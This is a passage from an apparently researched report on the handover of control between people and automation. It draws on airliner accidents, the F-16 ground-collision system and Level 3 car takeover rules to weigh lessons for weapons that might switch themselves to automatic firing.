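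| How the mode changed | Not looked at within 20 seconds |
|---|---|
| The pilot changed it | 34% |
| The computer changed it, as the pilot would expect | 31% |
| The computer changed it less predictably | 40% |

The pilots missed their own mode changes about as often as the computer's, but missing the computer's is more serious. A pilot who has just pressed a button has a good idea of the new mode without looking at the label. When the computer makes an unexpected change, the label may be the only notice the pilot gets.

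Björklund and colleagues found much the same in 2006, when six crews flew a Boeing 737 simulator between Amsterdam and London. The crews did not look at 40 per cent of the 418 mode changes with eye-tracking data. Company policy was to check each change on the display and then call it out. The crews called out only 146 of 521 changes, and in 114 of those callouts the pilot spoke before looking. They seem to have been announcing changes they expected, a habit that works for routine changes but does not help pilots notice unexpected ones.

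Pilots did not always take in the labels they looked at, either. In the 747 study described in *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), the experimenters planted inappropriate modes three times per flight, twice for pitch and once for engine power. Pilots looked at these modes on 31 occasions and pointed out the error once.

In another test, the experimenters left the aircraft in a mode that would keep it from starting its descent at the planned point. Four of the 20 pilots corrected this in time. Nine others looked at the mode label and did nothing. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised. Some may not have registered the label, and a larger one would help them, but it would not help any who read the label without knowing what it implied.

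### Why crews miss a change

Olson explained that pilots watch mainly for the effects they expect. They know when to look for a change that they commanded or that comes at an altitude they selected, but not for one triggered by an unexpected sensor reading. Mumaw and Billman compare this to an experiment in which people followed one part of the action in a video, and up to half of them failed to see someone in a gorilla suit walk through the scene.

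The cue is also easy to miss. On the 747, a green box surrounded a new mode label for ten seconds. In the studies that Mumaw and colleagues reviewed, pilots spent only 2 to 5 per cent of an automatic approach looking at the area where these labels appear. Pilots select modes on a separate panel, away from the label that shows the result.

A display that signals a problem by removing something is worse still. Late in their simulated flight, Sarter and Woods cut off the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway, and the symbols showing it disappeared. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the display. A weapon console would have the same fault if the only sign that it had switched to automatic was that requests for approval stopped appearing.

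Several different conditions can also lead to the same mode, so a pilot who knows one of them may not recognise another. Sarter and Woods give the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. The aircraft had entered a mode called "open descent", in which the engines go to idle and the computer ignores height limits stored in the flight plan. A pilot could select this mode in three ways:

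- by choosing a lower height and pulling the height knob;
- by pulling the speed knob while the aircraft was in its "expedite" mode;
- by choosing a lower height when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the height chosen earlier.

Sarter and Woods think the last of these contributed to the crash. The pilot made an ordinary selection that had an extra effect because of where the aircraft was. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late for the idle engines to deliver power. This change was partly commanded, much like the one that followed the 2003 order to make Patriot launchers ready.

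### Scandinavian 751: the throttles that moved forward

On 27 December 1991, a Scandinavian Airlines (SAS) MD-81 took off from Stockholm with clear ice on its wings. The ice broke off and damaged both engines, which began to surge, meaning the airflow through them repeatedly broke down. The timeline comes from the Swedish Board of Accident Investigation's *Air Traffic Accident on 27 December 1991 at Gottrora, AB county* (1993) and *McDonnell Douglas MD-81*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) account of the lessons.

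| Seconds after the captain began to raise the nose | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 | The right engine surges, and throttle control changes to an automatic mode |
| 35 | The throttle levers begin to advance |
| 43 | The captain slightly reduces power on the right engine, but the surging continues |
| 64 | The left engine surges, and the pilots do not notice |
| 76 | The right engine fails |
| 78 | The left engine fails |
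| 247 | The aircraft hits the ground in a field |

All 129 people aboard survived, although the fuselage broke into three pieces.

The automatic mode was part of a function called Automatic Thrust Restoration. Airlines often reduced power soon after take-off to limit noise, and if an engine then failed, the other might not provide enough thrust to keep the aircraft climbing. The function was meant to restore power without adding to the pilots' work. It armed automatically above 350 feet when the flight computer was set for take-off and both engines were below full go-around power. It activated when the engines' pressure ratios, a measure of thrust, differed by at least 0.25 and their fan speeds differed by at least 7 per cent in the same direction.

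Those conditions describe one healthy engine and one failed engine. A surging engine can meet them too, and more power makes a surge worse. The function also moved both throttle levers, because a single clutch connected them to the autothrottle. The designers had assumed that pushing a failed engine's lever forward would do no harm. They had not planned for trouble in both engines at once.

Authority over the engines therefore moved to the machine, and the only notice was a discreet indication on the instrument panel. According to the Swedish Board of Accident Investigation, nobody at SAS knew the function existed. The Board, as quoted in Fear of Landing's *The Christmas Miracle*, called the pilots' ignorance of it a "serious deficiency in flight safety". The manufacturer had fitted the function as standard, whether or not an airline used the noise procedure it was designed for.

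The captain had 53 seconds between the change of mode and the loss of the second engine. Even without the automatic function, he might not have been able to save the engines. He reduced the right engine's pressure ratio only from 1.904 to 1.870, or about 2 per cent, and SAS had not trained its pilots to recognise and correct surges. The Swedish investigators blamed the accident mainly on inadequate procedures for removing ice, and treated the missing training and the automatic function as contributory causes.

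In 1992 the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual. If an engine surged during take-off, pilots were to disconnect the autothrottle, reduce power on that engine and shut it down if the surging continued. The order left the function's trigger unchanged, so it protected an aircraft only if the crew recognised the surge and remembered to disconnect the autothrottle.

### Turkish 1951: landing mode at 2,000 feet

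On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 was approaching Amsterdam at nearly 2,000 feet when its left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, read minus 8 feet. The autothrottle got its height from that altimeter and was designed to close the throttles for touchdown once the aircraft was below 27 feet with its flaps out, so it closed them.

The computer already controlled the engines, so no authority passed to it from the crew when it switched from holding a speed to landing. Meanwhile, the autopilot was using the right-hand altimeter, which worked. It kept following the approach path and raised the nose to stay on it as the aircraft slowed.

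The crew's display showed "RETARD", which also appears when the autothrottle closes the throttles for an ordinary descent. The crew had joined the approach path from above and needed to descend and slow down, so they expected idle engines for most of the minute and a half before the stall warning. The captain had noticed the faulty altimeter because it had set off a false landing-gear warning. But according to the Dutch Safety Board's 2010 report, the manuals did not make clear that the autothrottle relied on that altimeter.

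The stall warning came at about 460 feet. The first officer pushed the throttles forward, and the captain took over the controls. The autothrottle was still connected and pulled the throttles back to idle. By the time the captain had disconnected it and applied full power, the aircraft was too low to recover. The crash killed nine of the 135 people aboard. Most of the pilots Sarter and Woods studied made the same mistake of leaving the autothrottle connected when asked about an abandoned take-off, where the throttles must be pulled back rather than pushed forward.

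An industry team later examined this accident and 17 other accidents and incidents in which crews had lost track of what their aircraft was doing. Mumaw and Billman report that in every case the crew's attention had shifted away from the flight path beforehand. The pilots at Amsterdam were finishing a checklist.

Boeing's remedy was an autothrottle computer that compares the readings of the two altimeters, and the FAA later required airlines to replace the older computers on many 737s. Unlike the MD-81 remedy, this one addresses what triggers the mode change, so it doesn't depend on a pilot noticing a word.

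### Air France 447: control returned at the worst moment

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed probes of an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The flight computers received conflicting speeds, so the autopilot and autothrust disconnected. The flight controls also changed from "normal law" to "alternate law", in which the computer no longer prevents the pilots from stalling the aircraft.

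This shift gave two co-pilots manual control of an airliner while the captain was on a rest break. Giving the crew authority may seem cautious when a machine's sensors are unreliable, but these co-pilots had to fly at high altitude, at night, with less protection and unreliable speed readings. An alarm signalled that the autopilot had disconnected, messages appeared on a screen, and one co-pilot read out the message about the lost protections. But the French investigation bureau, the BEA, found in its 2012 final report that the crew never recognised the stall.

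The speed readings were wrong for about a minute at most. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft left its safe range of flight less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. It hit the ocean 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing all 228 people aboard.

The stall warning also misled the crew. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computer rejected the readings that the warning depended on, and the warning stopped. When a pilot lowered the nose, which is how to recover from a stall, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. Someone relying on the warning alone would have concluded that lowering the nose made things worse.

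European regulators ordered airlines to replace most of the probes of that type. The BEA recommended more training in flying by hand at high altitude, and asked regulators to consider a display of the angle at which the wing meets the air, which would show an approaching stall directly. These measures made a sudden handover less likely and prepared pilots better for one, but they did not make the handover more gradual. For example, a computer that has lost its speed readings might still hold a safe pitch and power setting for half a minute while the pilots work out what has happened.

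### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302: one false sensor

Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, to the 737 MAX because the aircraft's new engines changed how it handled when the wings met the air at a steep angle. MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. If one sensor showed that the angle was too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. Each time, it could move the tail by 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees a second, which took just over nine seconds. A pilot could interrupt MCAS with a switch on the control column, but it started again if the reading was still too high five seconds after the pilot released the switch.

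On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had calibrated it wrongly. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the captain kept countering it. He then handed control to the first officer, who countered it less strongly, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea about 11 minutes after takeoff with 189 people aboard.

The pilots had chosen to fly by hand and had no reason to think that software could take over part of the job. According to Indonesia's 2019 investigation report, their manuals and training did not describe MCAS. An alert meant to warn the crew that the two angle sensors disagreed was not working on this aircraft. The pilots received other warnings, including a shaking control column and notices that their speed and height readings disagreed, but none of them indicated that MCAS was moving the tail.

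A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the night before. At the suggestion of a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, they flipped two switches that cut electrical power to the tail's trim motor, and flew on to Jakarta. The crew could reverse the mistaken change of control mode, but they had to find the right switches without knowing what was causing the problem.

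After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA told airlines that crews should use those switches. On 10 March 2019, the pilots of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used them when another faulty sensor set off MCAS soon after take-off. With the motor off, they had to turn a wheel by hand to raise the nose, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn it far enough. They turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people aboard.

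Ethiopia's final report attributed the crash to MCAS. American and French investigators agreed that MCAS had triggered it, but argued that the report paid too little attention to the crew, who had left the engines near take-off power. Both points seem right. The emergency procedure worked only if the crew also controlled the aircraft's speed, and they had to do so while several false warnings were sounding.

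Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide. Before allowing it back in service in 2020, the FAA required four changes relevant to system-invoked shifts. The software now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree by more than a set amount. It acts only once for each high reading. It cannot move the tail so far that a pilot can't hold the nose up by pulling on the control column. Pilots must also train for such failures in a simulator.

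### The Airbus recall of November 2025

In a different kind of case, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark on 30 October 2025 suddenly pitched down, injuring at least 15 people. The autopilot stayed on throughout. Airbus found that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer, and in late November European regulators ordered airlines to fix the affected aircraft before their next flight. The recall covered some 6,000 aircraft.

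Better mode awareness would not have helped the JetBlue pilots, because no mode had changed. In the earlier accidents, the software applied its rules as written to a false reading or a situation its designers had not foreseen. Checking a weapon's software for corrupted data would not reveal that kind of fault.

### What carries over to weapons

On three of these flights, a pilot corrected the machine's action, but the machine kept the authority to repeat it. The MD-81's automatic function was still raising power as the captain reduced it, the autothrottle at Amsterdam closed the throttles after the first officer had opened them, and MCAS repeatedly undid the Lion Air captain's corrections. Similarly, if an officer aborts one missile from a ship that has switched itself to automatic, the ship could still fire at the next track that meets its rules.

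A self-switching weapon would therefore need one control that both stops the current engagement and takes the weapon out of automatic. The weapon should then stay out of automatic until a person allows it back, even if the trigger condition is still true. The redesigned MCAS has a similar limit. However, a crew that mistook a real raid for a false alarm and used this control would lose the trigger's protection for the rest of the attack.

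Another lesson is to compare sensors, since a single false reading caused the change at Amsterdam and in both MAX crashes. Comparison works only when the sensors fail independently. Ice affected all of Air France 447's probes within about a minute, much as interference probably misled both Patriot batteries in 2003. Designers must also decide what the system does when sensors disagree. MCAS can stay off, because the MAX flies acceptably without it, but a ship under attack may have no safe default.

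Crews are likely to find it harder to keep track of a weapon's mode than pilots do an aircraft's. An aircraft that changes mode usually starts to climb, slow or dive, which gives its pilots a second chance to notice. A weapon that has switched to automatic behaves the same until a track meets its rules, so the first thing the crew notices may be a launch. If officers watched their mode labels no better than the 747 pilots did, they would still not have noticed about four in ten unexpected changes after 20 seconds, by which time a ten-second veto period would have ended. Officers should notice a loud alarm more reliably than a green box, although the crew of Air France 447 did not understand what had happened despite the alarms.

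Aviation has also relied heavily on pilots to recover from a wrong mode. After the MD-81 and Lion Air crashes, regulators first left the automatic function in place and told pilots how to switch it off. That can work because a wrong mode in flight usually causes damage over a minute or more, and some crews do recover, as the one on Lion Air's previous flight did. A crew cannot take back a shot, though it may have a few seconds to abort a missile in flight. A weapon's safeguards would therefore have to prevent the wrong change of mode, or take effect between that change and the first launch.

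## The fighter system that takes control to avoid the ground

Software that took over part of the flying contributed to several of those airliner crashes. American fighters carry the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes over completely for a few seconds to pull the jet up when it is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted. The US Air Force credits it with saving more than a dozen lives. Auto GCAS is the best-known success of machine-initiated takeover in a military aircraft, which makes it the best precedent for a weapon that switches itself to automatic.

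Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, absorbed in a target or unconscious. Such accidents account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024). Hobbs, Mote and colleagues describe a near-accident over Arizona in May 2016 in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). A student pilot passed out in a turn at almost nine times the force of gravity, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, in another jet, radioed him three times to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Rouse's argument applies fully to this case because an unconscious pilot cannot ask for help.

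### How the system decides to act

The project manager's slides, Skoog, in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, set out the method. The system needs no extra sensors, and it repeats these steps throughout the flight:

1. It takes the aircraft's position and looks up the surrounding terrain in a stored map. It divides the ground ahead into bands by distance and keeps the highest point in each, which gives a side-on outline of the terrain.
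2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now: a short delay, a roll to wings level, a pull at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and a climb.
3. It compares that escape path with the outline, adding a safety margin.
4. If the path clears the ground, the pilot keeps control. If the path touches the margin, the autopilot takes over and flies the recovery.
5. Once the aircraft will clear the terrain, control returns to the pilot.

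The system checks whether its escape manoeuvre would still work, so a pilot can dive straight at a target without triggering it as long as there is room to pull out. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, note that the system uses no machine learning. The F-16 version has only one manoeuvre, which engineers could check thoroughly beforehand.

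Its designers measure how close the ground is in seconds. In a simplified form,

time available = (h − d) / s

where h is the height above the ground, s is the rate of descent and d is the height the aircraft loses while pulling out. For a 5-g pull, d is roughly v² × (1 − cos γ) / 4g, where v is the speed, γ the dive angle and g the acceleration due to gravity. A jet diving at 45 degrees and 200 metres a second descends at 141 metres a second and needs about 300 metres to pull out. At 800 metres it has 3.5 seconds left, at 510 metres it has 1.5, and at 300 metres it has none. These figures leave out the time needed to roll level.

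The designers used the same measure to decide when a takeover would annoy pilots. In a 1995 study that Hobbs and colleagues describe, pilots flew toward the ground at various speeds and angles, pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting, and then rated the timing and their own anxiety. From the results, the designers set a limit of 1.5 seconds. A takeover with less time than that remaining is not a nuisance, because a pilot aware of the danger would already have pulled up.

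### Why avoiding the crash comes last

The developers gave the system three rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. The system exists to prevent collisions, but Hobbs and colleagues report that ranking this rule last was critical to getting the system accepted.

Under the first rule, the system may take control only if doing so is reasonably certain not to make things worse. For example, it must not roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground because a navigation unit has failed. It therefore does not act if any equipment it depends on has failed. It also does not act if the aircraft is refuelling in the air or flying too slowly, or if the wings meet the air at too steep an angle.

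The second rule keeps the system from acting during landings, when the pilot intends to reach the ground. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off. The system also has two settings, "norm" and "min". The "min" setting shrinks the safety margin for very low flying and gives less protection. Pilots who are disoriented but conscious can start a recovery themselves, so both the operator and the machine can invoke the same manoeuvre.

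### Tests and service record

Engineers worked on automatic ground avoidance for decades before squadrons received it. By Skoog's count, an experimental F-16 made over 2,500 automatic recoveries with more than 40 evaluation pilots, and in 1995 the system saved that aircraft from a crash. Skoog also counted seven accidents and five deaths that the system could have prevented since the later project began.

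The main tests for the production version ended in 2010. Crews aimed an F-16 at a Californian peak, starting with at least four seconds of available time and working down to three, two and 1.5, stopping earlier if they became uncomfortable. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance flight testing* (2010) reports more than 1,600 automatic recoveries over 103 flights. On the last flight, a Lockheed engineer aboard saw the jet fly low enough to kick up dirt from the desert floor without any unwanted activations. He had a stake in the system, having helped design it since 1989, but he would probably have noticed a false pull-up at that height.

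The Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in September 2014. Within months it made its first save, pulling a pilot out of a steep strafing attack "at the very last possible second", according to the programme's manager, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine. In two saves in 2020, the pilots had passed out but came round during the pull-up and helped with the recovery, according to Popular Science. The Arizona student also came round during the pull-up and helped. If a pilot stayed unconscious after the system returned control, the aircraft might head for the ground again, and the system would then have to repeat the recovery.

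Hobbs and Li count 12 F-16s and 13 pilots saved, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the same figures. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s, which use a different method of avoiding the ground. The Air Force began adding Auto GCAS to its F-35s in 2019, seven years ahead of plan according to Lockheed Martin's *Life Saving Anti-Collision Software Integrated Into First F-35s*. The F-35 version warns the pilot first and acts only if the pilot does not respond. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy is to start installing the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

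A count of saves leaves out any crashes the system failed to stop, so it doesn't give a success rate. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98 per cent of the F-16 deaths caused by flying into the ground. Officials were already using that figure in 2009, before any squadron had the system, so it came from tests modelled on past accidents. Comparing the number of such crashes per flying hour before and after 2014 would give better evidence. Still, 12 confirmed saves are strong evidence that the system works.

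Auto GCAS cannot help an aircraft that no longer responds to its controls. In January 2025 an F-35A crashed in Alaska after ice kept its landing gear from extending fully. According to MyBaseGuide's summary of the official report, all the valid sensors then indicated that the jet was on the ground, so it switched to its "on ground" control rules in mid-air. The pilot ejected. The switch was system-invoked, though not by Auto GCAS, and comparing sensors did not prevent it because the same ice had made them all wrong.

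### How pilots came to trust it

Pilots had reason to be wary of software that could take the controls a few hundred metres above the ground. During the system's development, one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off. The designers took this danger seriously and kept false alarms very rare. Edwards Air Force Base reports that after 2010 engineers further adjusted the predictions and margins to reduce unwanted activations while widening the protection.

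Hobbs and colleagues draw on interviews and other studies of fighter pilots to explain why the pilots came to accept the system. Being able to switch it off helped, and so, at least among test pilots, did knowing that it was 98 per cent reliable. Pilots also liked the manoeuvre itself, because they had been trained to roll level and pull. According to Hobbs and Li, pilots' opinion of the system improved as they used it and saw it behave the way their instructors had said it would.

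Few of these pilots can have seen the system save an aircraft, since there have been about a dozen saves among more than 600 aircraft. Most have instead seen it stay inactive on low flights when they did not need it. Ordinary flying is therefore a good test for false alarms but a poor one for missed dangers, which become known only when an aircraft crashes.

A navy could gather the same kind of evidence by running a weapon's trigger on patrol without connecting it to the weapon, and recording each time it would have switched the weapon to automatic. Aegis crews already test their doctrine statements in much the same way. A year of records would show how often ordinary traffic sets off the trigger. The records would give little evidence of how the trigger would perform in a real raid, and crews might still come to trust it too much, as Patriot crews did their software.

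### Where the comparison with weapons fails

Because no pilot wants to hit the ground, one who has not pulled up with less than 1.5 seconds left is almost certainly unaware or unconscious, so the system is not overriding a decision. A designer could copy this on a warship by leaving each shot to the crew until the last moment an interceptor could still stop the missile. But a crew that has not fired by then may be holding fire on purpose, and the ship's system could shoot down an aircraft the crew had chosen to spare.

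If officers had to mark every track they had decided to spare, their silence about a track would be more informative. Marking would also give them another job during an attack, and a forgotten mark could be fatal.

The ground is also far easier to recognise than an enemy. A mountain stays where the map shows it, and test crews could fly at the same peak until they understood how the system behaved. A weapon, by contrast, has to judge moving objects whose height, speed and heading the enemy can choose to set it off. Auto GCAS does depend on satellite navigation, so an enemy who falsified those signals might cause it to compare the escape path with the wrong terrain, unless its internal checks caught the error.

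Auto ACAS, a related system for avoiding other aircraft, solves a problem somewhat closer to a weapon's. It chooses among nine manoeuvres because both aircraft are moving. Even so, it only has to establish that another aircraft is there, not whose it is.

Auto GCAS holds control briefly, and the pilot can take it back during the recovery. A weapon's change of mode could be just as brief if the weapon returned to its previous setting after one engagement, but nobody can undo a shot once it has hit.

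A false activation of the fighter's system does less harm than a false activation of a weapon would, but Hobbs and colleagues still treat an unnecessary interruption of the mission as serious enough to justify requiring a very low rate of false alarms. A jet that suddenly climbs during a low attack loses its chance to fire and may expose itself to enemy fire. If designers demand that much caution for a mistake that usually kills no one, they should demand far more for one that could destroy an airliner.

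The risk also falls on different people. An F-16 pilot who leaves Auto GCAS on accepts the chance of an unwanted manoeuvre in return for protection from a crash. If a warship's weapon could switch itself to autonomous firing, passengers on a nearby airliner would bear the risk without getting any of the protection.

If a weapon followed the fighter's three rules, its first priority would be to avoid shooting at friendly and civilian aircraft, its second to avoid interfering with the crew's decisions, and its third to stop missiles. Under the argument from speed, stopping missiles would come first. The rules would also keep the weapon from switching itself to automatic when its friend-or-foe equipment had failed, a restriction that would have applied to Gettysburg in December 2024. A fighter can do without Auto GCAS for a while because its pilot is normally still flying, but a ship under attack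 might lose its automatic protection just when battle damage had made it most necessary.

### Which weapons come closest

Some defences share more of the fighter system's advantages than others.

| Defence | Reason for a crew to hold back | Likely harm if it acts by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS, for comparison | Almost none | An interrupted mission |
| Decoys | Other ships nearby | Wasted decoys, or danger to those ships |
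| Short-range gun over empty sea | Very little | Wasted ammunition |
| C-RAM at a land base | Friendly aircraft or people in the line of fire | Deaths among them |
| Long-range missiles in shared airspace | Any doubt about a track's identity | Loss of an aircraft and everyone aboard |
| Sentry gun aimed at people | Any doubt about who someone is | A person's death |

Decoys are the closest match to the fighter system because they don't have to destroy anything. They can still cause harm, as when a Phalanx gun fired at chaff from USS Missouri in 1991. But a ship would take much less risk by letting its decoys switch themselves to automatic and leaving its guns and missiles to the crew than by doing the reverse.

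A gun firing at an incoming missile over empty sea also comes close, provided the area really is empty. Crews can be wrong about that, as Gettysburg's watch was when it thought all the friendly aircraft had landed while some were still in the air. The area is easier to check for a gun like Phalanx, which reaches only about a mile. A missile with a range of 50 miles covers 2,500 times the area.

Auto GCAS is also not an argument for a trigger based on the crew's workload. It has saved unconscious pilots, but it does not measure whether the pilot is awake or busy. It responds to a narrow physical danger that its designers defined in advance, and it is on unless the pilot turns it off. It resembles a narrow doctrine statement in these respects, as does Inagaki's take-off rule. If a captain can be sure that the sea around the ship is empty, such a statement can stay active, and there is little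 need for the weapon to switch itself on.

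## Cars that hand control back to the driver

Auto GCAS returns control after a few seconds to a pilot who was flying the jet just before. Some cars keep control for much longer, and their drivers may watch a film on the motorway for half an hour, then have to drive again because the car has reached something it cannot handle. A crew would similarly have to take over if its weapon left automatic mode during a raid.

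Engineers grade driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road. Level 3, or conditional automation, is the only level at which the driver may look away but must resume control when the car issues a takeover request. At Level 4 the car needs no driver within the areas and conditions it was built for.

### The sequence in UN Regulation No. 157

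The main international rules for Level 3 cars are in UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157*, which took effect in January 2021. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to the regulation. The rules originally covered speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) raised the limit to 130 km/h.

The driver has to switch the system on deliberately and can take control back at any time. If the car needs to return control, it follows a fixed sequence. The distances below are for a car that travels at a constant 130 km/h until it begins to stop.

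| Seconds after the request | What the car does if the driver does not respond | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Issues the takeover request and keeps driving | 0 m |
| 4 | Has made the request more insistent by now | 144 m |
| 10 | May begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre", slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on | 361 m |
| 19 | Comes to rest, if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared | 524 m |

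The car can begin to stop sooner if it has a severe fault. According to UNECE, any built-in screen the driver was using for something else must also go blank when the request to take over starts.

After sounding a request to take over, the car keeps driving until the driver does so, which means control changes hands only with the driver's consent. The autopilot of Air France 447, by contrast, disconnected at once and left two surprised pilots flying. If the driver only takes hold of the wheel, the car must also check the direction of their eyes or head to confirm that they are attentive. This test is sensible, but a driver can look at the road without yet understanding what is happening on it.

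The regulation also provides for an emergency manoeuvre. If a collision is imminent, the car brakes hard or swerves without first asking the driver to take over, and it continues driving itself once the danger has passed. As with the fighter's pull-up, the machine starts the manoeuvre itself, but only to avoid an imminent collision and only in a mode that the driver chose.

The car may overrule its driver in one situation, by weakening or ignoring an input that would itself cause an imminent collision. A weapon with the same power would ignore an order to cease fire if it calculated that a missile was about to hit. A navy should not want that, because the order might come from an officer who had just recognised that the supposed missile was an airliner.

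### Five seconds or seven

*Take over!*, a 2013 experiment by Gold, Damböck and colleagues, tested how much warning a distracted driver needs. BMW employees sat in a moving simulator while the simulated car drove itself at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway. The researchers told them that the automation was flawless and gave them an absorbing visual task on a screen. After about a quarter of an hour, the vehicle ahead swerved aside and revealed crashed cars blocking the lane. The takeover request sounded at the same moment, either five or seven seconds before the car would hit them. The middle lane was empty, so the drivers could steer round the crash. Another group met the same crash while driving by hand, with no alarm.

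Drivers given five seconds' warning began to brake after an average of 2.06 seconds, or to steer after 2.27. Those given seven seconds began to brake after 3.10 seconds, or to steer after 3.65. They spent part of the extra two seconds deciding and part on the manoeuvre. The researchers judged the manoeuvre partly by its peak acceleration, since a car that brakes or turns harder is closer to losing its grip on the road.

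| Time to the crash when it came into view | Who had been driving | Drivers counted | Average peak acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | The car | 15 | 6.8 m/s² |
| 5 seconds | The person | 5 | 2.9 m/s² |
| 7 seconds | The car | 13 | 5.7 m/s² |
| 7 seconds | The person | 8 | 1.8 m/s² |

The most telling comparison is between the second and third rows. Drivers returning from the screen task with seven seconds' warning had more time left after they reacted than manual drivers with five seconds, yet their manoeuvres were about twice as violent. Slow reactions cannot explain this difference. The manual drivers already knew roughly what was around them, but the returning drivers had to find out while steering.

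Only a minority of the distracted drivers looked over their shoulder before changing lane. The blind spot was empty, but Gold and colleagues warn that there could have been collisions in both groups otherwise. Three drivers with five seconds' warning stopped unnecessarily or swerved on to the hard shoulder. The groups were small, especially those of manual drivers. The difference in acceleration between distracted and manual drivers was significant at both warning times, but the difference between five and seven seconds of warning was not.

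### How long people take when nobody hurries them

A driver may also have to resume control for a routine reason, such as a motorway exit. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to take over in non-emergency conditions, after either reading a newspaper or monitoring the car. The newspaper readers were slower and their times varied more. Takeover times across all the drivers ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017).

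At 130 km/h, a car following the UN sequence would have been stationary for more than six seconds by the time the slowest of these drivers responded. That driver had no deadline and might have been quicker with one. Stanton still advised designers to allow for the full range of response times instead of the average. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues likewise argue in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* that an "average driver" conceals the long tail of slow responses.

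*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) has the largest collection of results, combining 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The mean of those averages was 2.72 seconds, but they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave people a 60-second countdown.

Drivers evidently take longer to resume control when they have more time. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between being able to take over quickly and having a reason to, and they advise designers not to aim for a low average takeover time. A driver who takes eight seconds may be checking the mirrors, while one who takes two may be swerving without looking.

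Drivers also took 1.33 seconds longer on average to take over when they were holding a device. Those who had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment were about a second faster the next time, and those who could anticipate the request were about half a second faster. Drivers responded 1.41 seconds more slowly to a purely visual request than to one with sound, although few studies had compared the two.

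The statistical model predicts that a driver doing a visual task with free hands will respond to an urgent, audible request on a clear road in 2.15 seconds. Holding a device multiplies this time by 1.26, and having to take account of other traffic multiplies it by 1.20. Together they raise the prediction to about 3.25 seconds.

All these times end when the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. They do not measure when the driver understood the scene or whether the action was a good one. The averages also leave out drivers who never responded, who are the most likely to crash. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and the researchers say their figures cannot establish how much warning is safe.

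*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang et al., 2025) reviews takeover time, the time available and the quality of the takeover together. It credits the 2019 analysis with finding that drivers given more time take over more slowly but perform better. That analysis did find that they take over more slowly, but it measured only takeover time. The link with better driving comes from other work, including Radlmayr and Bengler's review of eleven studies. They thought that less than seven seconds was too little for a fully distracted driver.

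Returning control gradually can make the change easier for the driver. Gold, Damböck and colleagues, in *Partially Automated Driving as a Fallback Level of High Automation*, tested a car that switched to partial automation when it reached its limit, so the driver first had to supervise it instead of steering straight away. This gives the driver time to look around, provided the car can still drive itself.

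### Level 3 cars in late 2026

The carmakers that first introduced these cars in Europe are now withdrawing them. In 2021 the Honda Legend, on sale in Japan, was one of the few cars that did not need constant supervision, according to Fortune (2021). Mercedes followed with Drive Pilot, which German regulators approved at the end of that year. InsideEVs describes it as the only Level 3 system certified in the United States, where it worked in California and Nevada at up to 40 miles an hour. The driver had ten seconds to respond to a request to take back control, according to EVMagz.

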